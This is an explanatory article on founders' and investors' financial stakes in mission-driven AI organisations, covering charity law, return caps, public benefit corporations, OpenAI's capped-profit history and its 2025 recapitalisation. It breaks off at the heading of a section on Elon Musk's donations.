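# Financial interests of founders and donors in capped-return and mission-driven AI organisations

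## Profit limits, ownership stakes and conflicts of interest: the basics

Some organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) combine a public mission with private money. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 to 2025 its for-profit arm capped what investors could earn. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Both needed far more capital than donors usually supply, and both hire people who could earn a lot elsewhere. So both have offered stakes to many of the people whose job is to put the mission first. A stake is any claim on a company's future profits or sale value, such as shares, options or profit units. Some people declined their stakes, while Anthropic's founders accepted theirs and pledged to give most of the wealth away.

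Researchers in law and economics have long asked whether a financial stake distorts or improves its holder's judgement, and most of their work on this question is not about AI.

### Why a charity has no owners

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and receive whatever profit the directors pay out. A charity has no shareholders. It can earn a surplus, even a large one, but it has to keep the money or spend it on its purpose.

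US law forbids private inurement, which is the passing of a charity's income or assets to its insiders. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), a manual from the US tax authority, lists officers, directors, founders, contributors and key employees among the people who may count as insiders. Courts look at who actually controls the organisation, so a job title alone does not settle whether someone is an insider. The ban has no minimum amount, so a charity that lets any of its earnings reach an insider risks its tax exemption, however good its other work is.

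Insiders may still draw reasonable pay and sell goods to the charity at a fair price. In one ruling that the IRS describes, a hospital could pay a radiologist under a contract they had negotiated at arm's length, as strangers would. In another case, a church's founder took no salary, but the church assumed the founder's debts and provided free premises, and it lost in court. A deal that earns the charity money can still be inurement, depending on whether the people in control protected the charity's interests at every stage.

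Unlike an investor, a donor does not get a financial stake in return for their money. The IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025) defines a charitable contribution as a gift made without getting or expecting anything of equal value. The donor also cannot reserve a right to get the money back, because under a 1966 ruling, a trust that returns its principal to its creator when it ends does not qualify as a charity. Someone who gives $1 million to a charity that later controls a business worth billions has no claim on that value, whereas someone who had bought $1 million of shares in the business would have a claim on part of it.

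A charity may, however, control a company that has investors. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) calls such a charity an enterprise foundation and gives the Danish brewer Carlsberg as an example. A foundation holds the controlling interest in Carlsberg and spends its dividends on scientific research. Other people can own the remaining shares because their profit comes from the company, not the charity's funds. But inurement becomes a concern again if the charity sells something to its insiders for less than it is worth.

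### Four forms on one scale

Legal forms differ in who may receive profit and in what directors must aim at, and the two do not always move together.

| Form | Who may receive profit | Ceiling on profit | What directors must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nobody, as an owner | No distribution at all | The charitable purpose |
| Company with a return cap | Investors and staff, up to the cap | Usually a multiple of the sum invested | Depends on the legal form and the contract |
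| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | None | A balance of profit, public purpose and the people affected |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | None | Shareholders' financial interests |

A return cap is a contractual limit on how much the holder of a stake can receive. No statute sets the cap, so the contract determines the size of the multiple, who gets any money above the cap, and who can change the terms later.

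A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, has offered the form since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other groups only to the extent that doing so advances shareholders' financial interests.

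This changes what directors may do, but not how much money a shareholder can make. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware dropped the supermajority vote required to convert into or out of this corporate form, which made leaving it easier.

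The first court ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors came on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a private company that raised money from two existing investors, whose combined holding would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders objected that the committee handling the deal had not properly tested the market, but the court dismissed the case. When control of an ordinary company is for sale, directors must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot pursue price alone. The law protects their decision if it is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgement would approve it. The form therefore lets directors put the mission ahead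 of money but does little to make them do so.

### Shares, options, vesting and dilution

Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth $1 each and grants an engineer 100,000 of them, or 1%. The grant vests over four years, which means the engineer earns 25,000 shares for each year they stay. Someone who leaves after two years keeps 50,000 and forfeits the rest.

At the two-year mark the company raises $50 million by selling 2.5 million new shares to an investor at $20 each. There are now 12.5 million shares, so at that price the company is worth $250 million. The engineer's full grant has fallen from 1% of the company to 0.8%, which is called dilution. Dilution need not make anyone poorer. Here the grant's value has risen from $100,000 to $2 million, and half of the grant has vested.

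Many companies instead grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. If that price were $1, the engineer's vested half would be worth $950,000, because each $20 share would still cost $1 to buy. If the share price fell to 50 cents, the options would not be worth exercising, while shares would keep half their original value.

Now add a return cap of ten times the sum invested. The investor put in $50 million, so $500 million is the most it can receive. It owns 20% of the company. If a buyer pays $5 billion for the whole, an uncapped investor collects $1 billion, whereas the capped one collects $500 million and the other $500 million goes wherever the contract directs. With no further dilution, the cap starts to bind only at a sale price of $2.5 billion. Below that figure the capped investor gains from each extra dollar exactly as any other shareholder would. (Staff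 who paid nothing for their stake need a differently worded ceiling, since ten times nothing is nothing.)

### The case for limiting profit

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the best-known explanation of why anyone would accept such limits. Some customers cannot tell whether they are getting good service, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A patient rushed to hospital cannot compare prices or judge the treatment, and a family choosing a nursing home will not be there to see how the staff behave at night. Such customers have reason to prefer a provider that cannot take the savings from poor service as profit.

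Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this into a small mathematical model, and its founder is entirely selfish. The founder first chooses a legal form, then sells one unit of a product, and only afterwards decides on its quality, *q*. No court can verify that quality. Customers pay

P = z − m(q* − q̂),

where z is the price of a product of the best quality q*, q̂ is the quality they expect, and m measures how much they care about a shortfall. Making the product costs c(q), and each extra step of quality costs more than the last. Skimping also costs the founder b for each unit of missing quality, through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

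The founder chooses quality after being paid. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps every dollar saved on quality, and so raises quality only until its marginal cost, c′(q₁), equals b, the harm to reputation and conscience that one more unit of quality avoids. The founder of a nonprofit cannot take the savings home and can only spend them on perquisites such as better offices or longer holidays. A dollar of perquisites is worth only d to the founder, with d below 1, so the condition becomes d × c′(q₂) = b, which gives a higher quality. For example, if the cost of quality is q²/2 and a dollar of perquisites is worth 50 cents, the nonprofit's quality is twice that of the for-profit firm.

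Customers foresee all this and pay the nonprofit more. A selfish founder will choose the nonprofit form when

(b + m)(q₂ − q₁) − [c(q₂) − c(q₁)] > (1 − d)[P₂ − c(q₂)].

The left side is the gain from being able to promise better quality. The right side is the founder's loss from making that promise, which is the profit P₂ − c(q₂) multiplied by the share of its value that disappears when the founder cannot take it as cash.

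The right-hand side grows with profit, so Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. This matters for an AI developer because a founder may choose a profit limit when the expected profit is small or remote, and later find the limit very expensive.

The model depends on exploitation of outsiders hurting them, bringing in money and having some non-financial drawback for the founder. In addition, the promise is worth something only if the founder cannot collect the revenue and then convert the firm into an ordinary company. In 2001 Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the promise fairly credible, because it restricted what a converted firm could do with its profits, though they acknowledged some abuses.

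Donors need the protection more than customers do. A dissatisfied customer can often go elsewhere, but a donor cannot take the money back and rarely has a contract specifying what it was for. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, went further and argued that contract failure explains only the nonprofits that depend on donations, because those built around customers solve a different problem.

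*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, makes a harsher criticism. It argues that poor work saves effort as well as money, and that a nonprofit manager can enjoy the saved effort in full. It also denies that the nonprofit form is a useful signal, because an untrustworthy provider can adopt it at least as easily as an honest one. The point about effort seems right, and it limits the scope of the Glaeser-Shleifer argument. A profit limit weakens the temptation to cheat for money, but does nothing about laziness, ambition or the wish to be first. An AI developer might hurry a safety test to save money or to beat a rival. The danger to outsiders is the same in both cases, but a profit limit directly addresses only the first motive.

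### The case for ownership

Jensen and Meckling (1976) argue in *Theory of the Firm* that whenever one person, the agent, makes decisions on behalf of another, the principal, their interests will differ somewhere. The principal spends money on watching the agent, the agent spends money on giving guarantees, and some loss remains anyway. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of these three amounts "agency costs".

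Jensen and Meckling's main example is a founder who manages a company and sells part of it. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the company's money on a needlessly grand office loses the whole dollar. If the founder keeps 95% of the shares, the founder loses 95 cents and the outside shareholders lose five. As the founder's share shrinks, the founder bears less of the office's cost. Jensen and Meckling thought that reduced effort probably did more damage than grand offices, because a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for new ventures or master a difficult technology.

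Outside buyers expect this and pay less for their shares. Suppose a company is worth $10 million under a founder who owns all of it, but will be worth $9 million once the founder has sold 40% and started to spend more freely. Buyers will pay 40% of $9 million, or $3.6 million, and the founder's remaining shares will be worth $5.4 million. The founder therefore bears the entire $1 million loss, less whatever the perquisites are worth to him or her. This gives founders their own reasons to accept audits and other checks.

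Taken at face value, the argument counts against every arrangement in which a leader declines to own shares, because a chief executive without shares neither bears the cost of waste nor gets the reward for effort.

But Jensen and Meckling assume that outside owners get nothing from the company except wealth, which doesn't hold for mission-driven organisations. They count charitable contributions among a manager's private pleasures, so a manager who spends company money on a public good is indulging a personal taste at the owners' expense, just like one who orders thicker carpets. If the organisation exists for its mission, spending on that mission serves its purpose, and shares reward the manager for pursuing it only as far as it is profitable. The model also holds the manager's salary constant and allows for only one financing decision, so it is of little use for understanding bonuses or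 a founder who must go back to investors every year.

Hwang and Lund doubt that managers without owners to watch them must perform badly. Foundations and other nonprofits run breweries, confectioners and furniture makers, where customers can judge the product well, so contract failure explains little. They propose that a sincere purpose can partly substitute for shareholder supervision by giving managers a direction, motivating staff and giving outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. Anthropic is their opening example. On their account, sincerity depends on giving up profit, so a visible sacrifice by founders would be useful to the business itself.

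The evidence for this is weaker than the theory. Hwang and Lund call it anecdotal and say that this kind of success is hard to quantify. They do cite figures showing that about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofit hospitals. Survival is some evidence against gross mismanagement, though a hospital can stay open without being well run.

The two economic arguments differ less about how managers will behave than about whose losses matter more, those of shareholders when managers have too little reason to make money or those of customers and donors when managers have too much. Glaeser and Shleifer also predict that nonprofit managers will take more perquisites, but they treat this as a drawback to accept in return for being trusted. A return cap is an attempt to limit both kinds of loss, but as the $2.5 billion threshold in the example shows, it does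 not reduce the holder's incentive to seek profit until the company is already very valuable.

### Conflict of interest and its remedies

A conflict of interest is a personal interest that could bias someone's judgement in a role they hold on behalf of others. It differs from bias itself, which outsiders can seldom observe, and from wrongdoing, which is the breach of a rule or duty. A director who owns shares in a supplier has a conflict of interest even if the supplier is the best one available and the director followed every rule. Friendship or pride can also badly bias a director who owns no shares.

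The legal definition of a conflict of interest can be narrower than the everyday one. Under the Delaware Code, owning shares in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against the public purpose, unless the same holding would create one in an ordinary company. Without a rule like this, hardly any founder could vote on the questions that define the company. Under the rule, a board can still count in law as disinterested even if all its members would grow richer from choosing profit. Such a board may have no disinterested directors in the everyday sense, meaning board members with no financial interest in the decision being voted on.

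Refusing the financial interest is the most thorough of the usual remedies. It removes the financial motive from the start, but leaves the attractions of power and reputation, which are considerable in a leading AI company. It also creates the problem that Jensen and Meckling described, and it may deter able people who are not already rich.

Selling an existing stake has nearly the same result, if the holder can find a buyer. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a holder cannot sell shares that have not yet vested. The sale may also create a new problem, because the seller often knows more about the company's prospects than the buyer.

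Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. In the Delaware case of July 2026, one of the investors had two nominees on the board, so the board handed the negotiation to an independent committee. Recusal works for a single transaction that disinterested colleagues can take over. It works poorly when a chief executive's stake rises or falls with nearly every decision, or when everyone on the board holds shares. The remaining colleagues may also know what the absent member wants.

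Disclosure means telling a board, regulator, court or the public about a conflict of interest. It is the least burdensome remedy and changes the least, because the person keeps the interest and the audience must work out how far to discount that person's judgement. To do that, they need to know the size of the stake and its terms, including any cap and vesting schedule, before the decision is made. They also need some power to act on what they learn. For example, a board can remove a conflicted member from a vote, but a donor who learns of the stake after giving the money can do very little.

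## OpenAI's cap on returns, from 2019 to its removal in 2025

OpenAI spent a little over three years as an ordinary charity that paid for its research with donations. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would never cover the computing power it wanted. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a business, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company, moved most of its staff there and offered investors a limited share of any profits. The caps lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI recapitalised and exchanged every capped stake for ordinary shares.

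### The 2019 terms

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a form of business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI (2019) published the main terms when it announced the partnership.

OpenAI negotiated a separate return cap with each partner in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to agree lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI predicted that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff.

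Some people thought a cap of 100 times was so high that it was effectively no cap. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit only after making $1 billion, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have served many of the same goals.

The paperwork for investors and staff opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that OpenAI's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The warning added that OpenAI might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research without owing investors anything. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general, quotes the warning given to investors. Everyone who took a stake also signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, came first,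 even if that cost them the whole stake. These terms made it hard for an investor to complain if the nonprofit sacrificed profit for the mission, but they did not oblige the nonprofit to do so.

Two further rules dealt with the directors' own stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time, so the board of March 2019, which had eight members, could include at most three such people. And where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. OpenAI's example was any decision about paying money out to investors and employees. (Fortune (2023) later reported that every director had to be free of a stake, which is stricter than the rule OpenAI had published.)

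The voting rule was easy to apply to payouts but much harder to apply to other decisions, because someone had to judge whether each one involved a conflict of interest. OpenAI did not name anyone to do this in its announcement. Releasing a product early, for example, can raise the value of every stake without looking like a financial decision. The rules also covered only stakes in the partnership, so they did not apply to a director whose own company did business with OpenAI.

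OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes". The parties could also renegotiate the contracts, so the cap lacked the permanence that Glaeser and Shleifer's model requires.

### Staff profit units

Employees received profit participation units, each a claim on a portion of the partnership's future profits, up to a cap. OpenAI described these stakes as "startup-like equity", and like shares they became more valuable as the company's prospects improved. But the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, so the units gave employees no say in choosing directors and would pay out only if the board decided to distribute profits.

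Employees had invested no money, so their cap had to be a multiple of something else, such as the estimated value of their units when granted. OpenAI's announcement gave no formula. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the cap for the earliest employees at 100 times, the same as for the first investors. If that multiple applied to the value at grant, an engineer who received units worth $100,000 in 2019 could have collected up to $10 million.

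OpenAI had no profits to distribute, but staff could sell their units for cash in a tender offer, in which outside investors buy from employees at a set price. Fortune (2023), in *Inside the structure of OpenAI's looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs*, described the documents for one such sale. The venture capital firms that took part could receive up to $150 billion if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

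Tender offers change the incentive that the cap was supposed to moderate. An employee who sells receives a price based on the profits investors currently expect, and the buyer takes on the long wait and the risk that profits never come. The seller's gain depends on the company's valuation at the time of the sale, so staff could gain a great deal from a rising valuation many years before anyone came near a cap.

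OpenAI argued that it could not recruit or keep the researchers it needed without the units. Its lawyers denied that the arrangement amounted to private inurement. They argued that a charity may advance its mission through a for-profit business that also enriches employees and investors, as long as the charity stays in control. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

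### Microsoft's terms and the order of payment

Microsoft first invested in 2019 and had invested or promised about $13 billion by early 2023. Fortune reported in November 2023 that Microsoft held a minority stake in an operating company, while the nonprofit, the employees and the other investors jointly owned the holding company that held the majority. The nonprofit controlled the holding company through another company. Microsoft's stake did not give it a seat on the nonprofit's board.

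The size of Microsoft's cap became public through documents that Fortune saw in January 2023. Trial evidence confirmed it in 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* puts the cap at 100 times Microsoft's initial investment, which does not match the trial evidence.

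Fortune's documents also set out the order of payment. The "first close partners", probably the earliest investors, would get their original money back before anyone else. Then 75% of OpenAI's profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its investment. At that rate, OpenAI would have to earn about $17 billion in profit to return Microsoft's $13 billion. OpenAI was projecting a loss of more than $508 million for 2022.

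The nonprofit was entitled to the excess only after every partner had reached its cap. It also had a small capped stake, which it received in 2019 in exchange for assets transferred to the partnership. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the court that the agreement valued this contribution at $60.8 million and capped the stake at 100 times that amount, or $6.08 billion. According to Schizer, all the caps under the 2023 agreement added up to $275 billion. The nonprofit would therefore receive about 2% of the first $275 billion and everything beyond it.

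Schizer questioned whether Microsoft's contribution could have been worth 15 times the nonprofit's. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company had taken a large risk and might have ended up with nothing. The comparison makes the 2023 terms look slightly worse for the nonprofit than they were, because it leaves out the nonprofit's uncapped claim on profits above $275 billion. But that claim was worth something only if profits passed that amount.

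Microsoft also earned money from OpenAI in ways that a cap on its investment did not limit. Piedmont Exedra (2026), covering the same testimony, listed payments for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, alongside a profit share and the return on its equity. OpenAI needs a great deal of computing, so Microsoft can profit as a supplier however low the cap on its stake.

### The annual rise in the cap

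Suppose one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake becomes worth $3 billion. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, the investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit receives the remaining $2 billion.

In 2023, however, the press reported that OpenAI had changed the rule so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, the multiple after *n* rises is 100 × 1.2ⁿ. If each rise is instead 20% of the original cap, the multiple is 100 × (1 + 0.2*n*).

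| Annual rises so far | Cap if compounded | Nonprofit's part of $3 billion | Cap if not compounded | Nonprofit's part of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | $2 billion | 100 times | $2 billion |
| 5 | 249 times | $0.5 billion | 200 times | $1 billion |
| 10 | 619 times | Nothing | 300 times | Nothing |

If the annual rises compound, the amount left for the nonprofit falls to about $14 million after six rises. Without compounding, the cap reaches $3 billion, the full value of the stake, in the tenth year. After that, the nonprofit would receive something only if the stake had grown in the meantime. Under compounding, the stake would have to keep growing by more than 20% a year to stay above the cap.

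The trial evidence suggests that the cap's annual increases compounded. GeekWire reported that a footnote in the Microsoft memo provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the $92 billion within four years. Four increases of 20% multiply a sum by 2.07 if compounded and by 1.8 if not. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures in his testimony. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the increase publicly. In a May 2025 letter, its lawyers told California's attorney general that the returns were capped but did not mention that the caps were growing.

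There is a reasonable case for letting a cap grow, since a billion dollars in 2035 is worth less than a billion in 2025 and an investor who has to wait longer will want more. But Luciano-Adams reported that Microsoft's target also rose with inflation, separately from the 20% annual increase. Few investments grow by 20% a year for long, so a cap that does will limit returns only if the company succeeds extraordinarily and quickly. The 2019 announcement had led readers to expect the multiples to fall.

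### The October 2025 recapitalisation

By 2024 investors were pressing OpenAI to abandon the caps. According to Business Standard, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised late that year would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional one with uncapped shares. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank also depended on lifting the cap. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because the structure lacked "traditional and easy-to-understand" shares.

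OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In September OpenAI's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

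The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The partnership's successor became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

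All of them now own the same kind of ordinary share, whose value can rise with the company's without limit. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* values Microsoft's new stake at $135 billion, above its old limit of $92 billion, or $110 billion after one annual rise. Microsoft also kept its right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. (GeekWire later cited a report that put a limit of $38 billion on these payments.) Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

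The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy shares in future at a fixed price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, or about 16.6% growth a year. The nonprofit gets more shares the further the price rises above that threshold.

OpenAI's public description does not give the number of shares the warrant covers. As a hypothetical example, a typical warrant might let its holder buy 100 shares at $10 each and be issued when a share costs $1. If the share price reaches $10, the warrant is worth nothing. At $20, the holder gains $10 per share, or $1,000, which is the value of 50 shares. At $40, the gain is $3,000, or the value of 75 shares. OpenAI's warrant partly replaces the nonprofit's old claim on returns above the cap, since both pay the nonprofit most when OpenAI does extremely well.

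The nonprofit's first tax filing after the deal valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. The rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the warrant was worth almost a fifth as much as the shares.

The nonprofit's 26% stake can shrink, because new share sales dilute it like any other shareholder's. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* records a funding round of $122 billion in March 2026 that valued the company at $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the round alone would have cut 26% to about 22%, worth $190 billion. This fits testimony at the May 2026 trial that the stake was approaching $200 billion.

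### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California each agreed, on conditions, not to object to the deal, but neither formally approved it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains a longer set.

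Most of the conditions concern control. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It must consent in writing before the company changes its mission, agrees to a sale or gives anyone else a vote in electing directors. These powers come from the nonprofit's special Class N shares and last as long as it holds them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its Class N rights.

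On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI system, even one within the company's own risk limits. This goes further than the usual balancing duty in a public benefit corporation, but its reach is uncertain because the company's articles of incorporation do not define safety and security decisions, as Aguilar and Bracy point out.

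The memorandum also requires most of the company's directors to be independent. They cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgement. The board therefore decides which of its own members are independent. The definition does not mention shares, so it does not in itself prevent an independent director from owning some.

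The new rule covers business ties and personal relationships, which the 2019 rule did not, but it is weaker in other respects. It relies on the opinion of a director's colleagues, whereas the 2019 rule relied on the fact of whether the director held a stake. The memorandum also does not repeat the ban on interested directors voting where profit and mission may conflict. Instead, it calls for "robust" conflict of interest policies and for audit, pay and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, have objected that three of the directors whom OpenAI calls independent run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its commercial activity.

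The two boards also overlap almost completely. At closing, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, the head of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The conditions required a second nonprofit director who was not on the company's board within a year, and yearly training for the rest on their duties to the mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the fiercest critics of the deal's financial terms, but in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* he judged the terms on control about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a public benefit corporation. He thought they might matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits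 if people honoured them.

### Was the nonprofit underpaid?

The table below compares the nonprofit's 26% with what it would have received under the old terms. It assumes that the company's whole value is paid out at once, and it excludes everyone who invested after the 2023 agreement. If there is too little money to fill every cap, partners are assumed to share it in proportion to their caps. The last column applies ten compounded increases of 20%, which would raise the total of the caps from $275 billion to about $1.7 trillion.

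| Company value | 26% of the shares | Old terms, caps at $275 billion | Old terms after ten rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $65 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion |
| $852 billion | $222 billion | $583 billion | $19 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $981 billion | $28 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion, before any warrant shares | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |

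With the caps at $275 billion, the old terms are better for the nonprofit if the company is worth more than about $363 billion. After the caps have risen ten times, that threshold is about $2.25 trillion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the deal, and SmartAsset cites a report that it raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026.

Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thinks a loss of over $500 billion is plausible, though he left the full calculation to others. He at first assumed that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, but later corrected this. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. He drew on financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps came to about $272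 billion. Mowshowitz thought this was too low, but it is very close to the $275 billion that Schizer later gave in court.

If the company is worth $500 billion, the table implies that the nonprofit lost about $100 billion. Counting one annual rise in the cap, for 2025, reduces the loss to roughly $47 billion, and the claims of investors who joined after 2023 would reduce it further. The nonprofit could not have lost more than $500 billion at that valuation, because it kept $130 billion of the company's value.

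But OpenAI's future value is very uncertain, so a claim on returns above the caps is worth more than the table suggests. Suppose the company has an equal chance of being worth nothing or $1 trillion, for an expected value of $500 billion. The nonprofit's 26% stake is then worth $130 billion on average. With the caps at $275 billion, the old terms would give the nonprofit either nothing or $731 billion, an average of about $365 billion. Its average loss from the change is therefore about $235 billion, close to Mowshowitz's lower figure. But if the company reaches $1 trillion only after ten annual rises in the caps, the old terms are worth just $11 billion on average.

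So the answer depends largely on how fast OpenAI grows and on whether the 20% rises would have applied to every partner. Mowshowitz's case is strong if very large profits come within a few years. If they take a decade or more, the nonprofit probably did better by accepting shares, unless the profits reach several trillion dollars.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion in an extreme case. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nearly all of that, and about 95% even after the cap had risen ten times. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", but he agrees that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, which are the futures OpenAI designed the cap for.

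In reply, OpenAI points out that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI also argues that the business can raise more money without the caps, so the nonprofit owns part of a larger business, and that the warrant could make the nonprofit the biggest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

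That last point has some force, because the old claim had produced very little money for charity. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and that it gave out $7.6 million in 2024. It began 2025 with about $14 million. Since the deal it has promised $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI, with $1 billion of grants due within a year of March 2026. A charity can sell shares or borrow against them without waiting for the company to pay its investors $275 billion.

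The argument about fundraising is less convincing. New investors may well have insisted on uncapped shares, but Mowshowitz asks why OpenAI had to lift the caps on stakes that investors had already bought. One answer is that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position. That explains why the nonprofit gave up part of its claim, but not whether it received fair value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave staff a different explanation in May 2025, saying that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but no longer did in a world with many AGI companies. But investors would have had little reason to care about removing the caps if OpenAI was unlikely to exceed them.

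The attorneys general looked at the price. Delaware made the nonprofit's fair financial treatment one of the three aims of its review and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, but its announcement did not include the bank's findings. In his memorandum, California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and reserved the right to act if the information proved wrong. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that the California attorney general's office, responding to their coalition's request for public records, had confirmed that it was still investigating OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the price was fair, because the court dismissed it in May 2026 as filed too late.

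## Elon Musk, a donor who refused a stake in OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its largest donor in the first two years, but he has never owned a stake in it. In 2017 he sought a majority stake in a planned for-profit successor. The talks failed, he left in 2018, and he later turned down at least two offers of a stake in the capped partnership. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its leaders, accusing them of stealing a charity.

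### About $38 million in gifts

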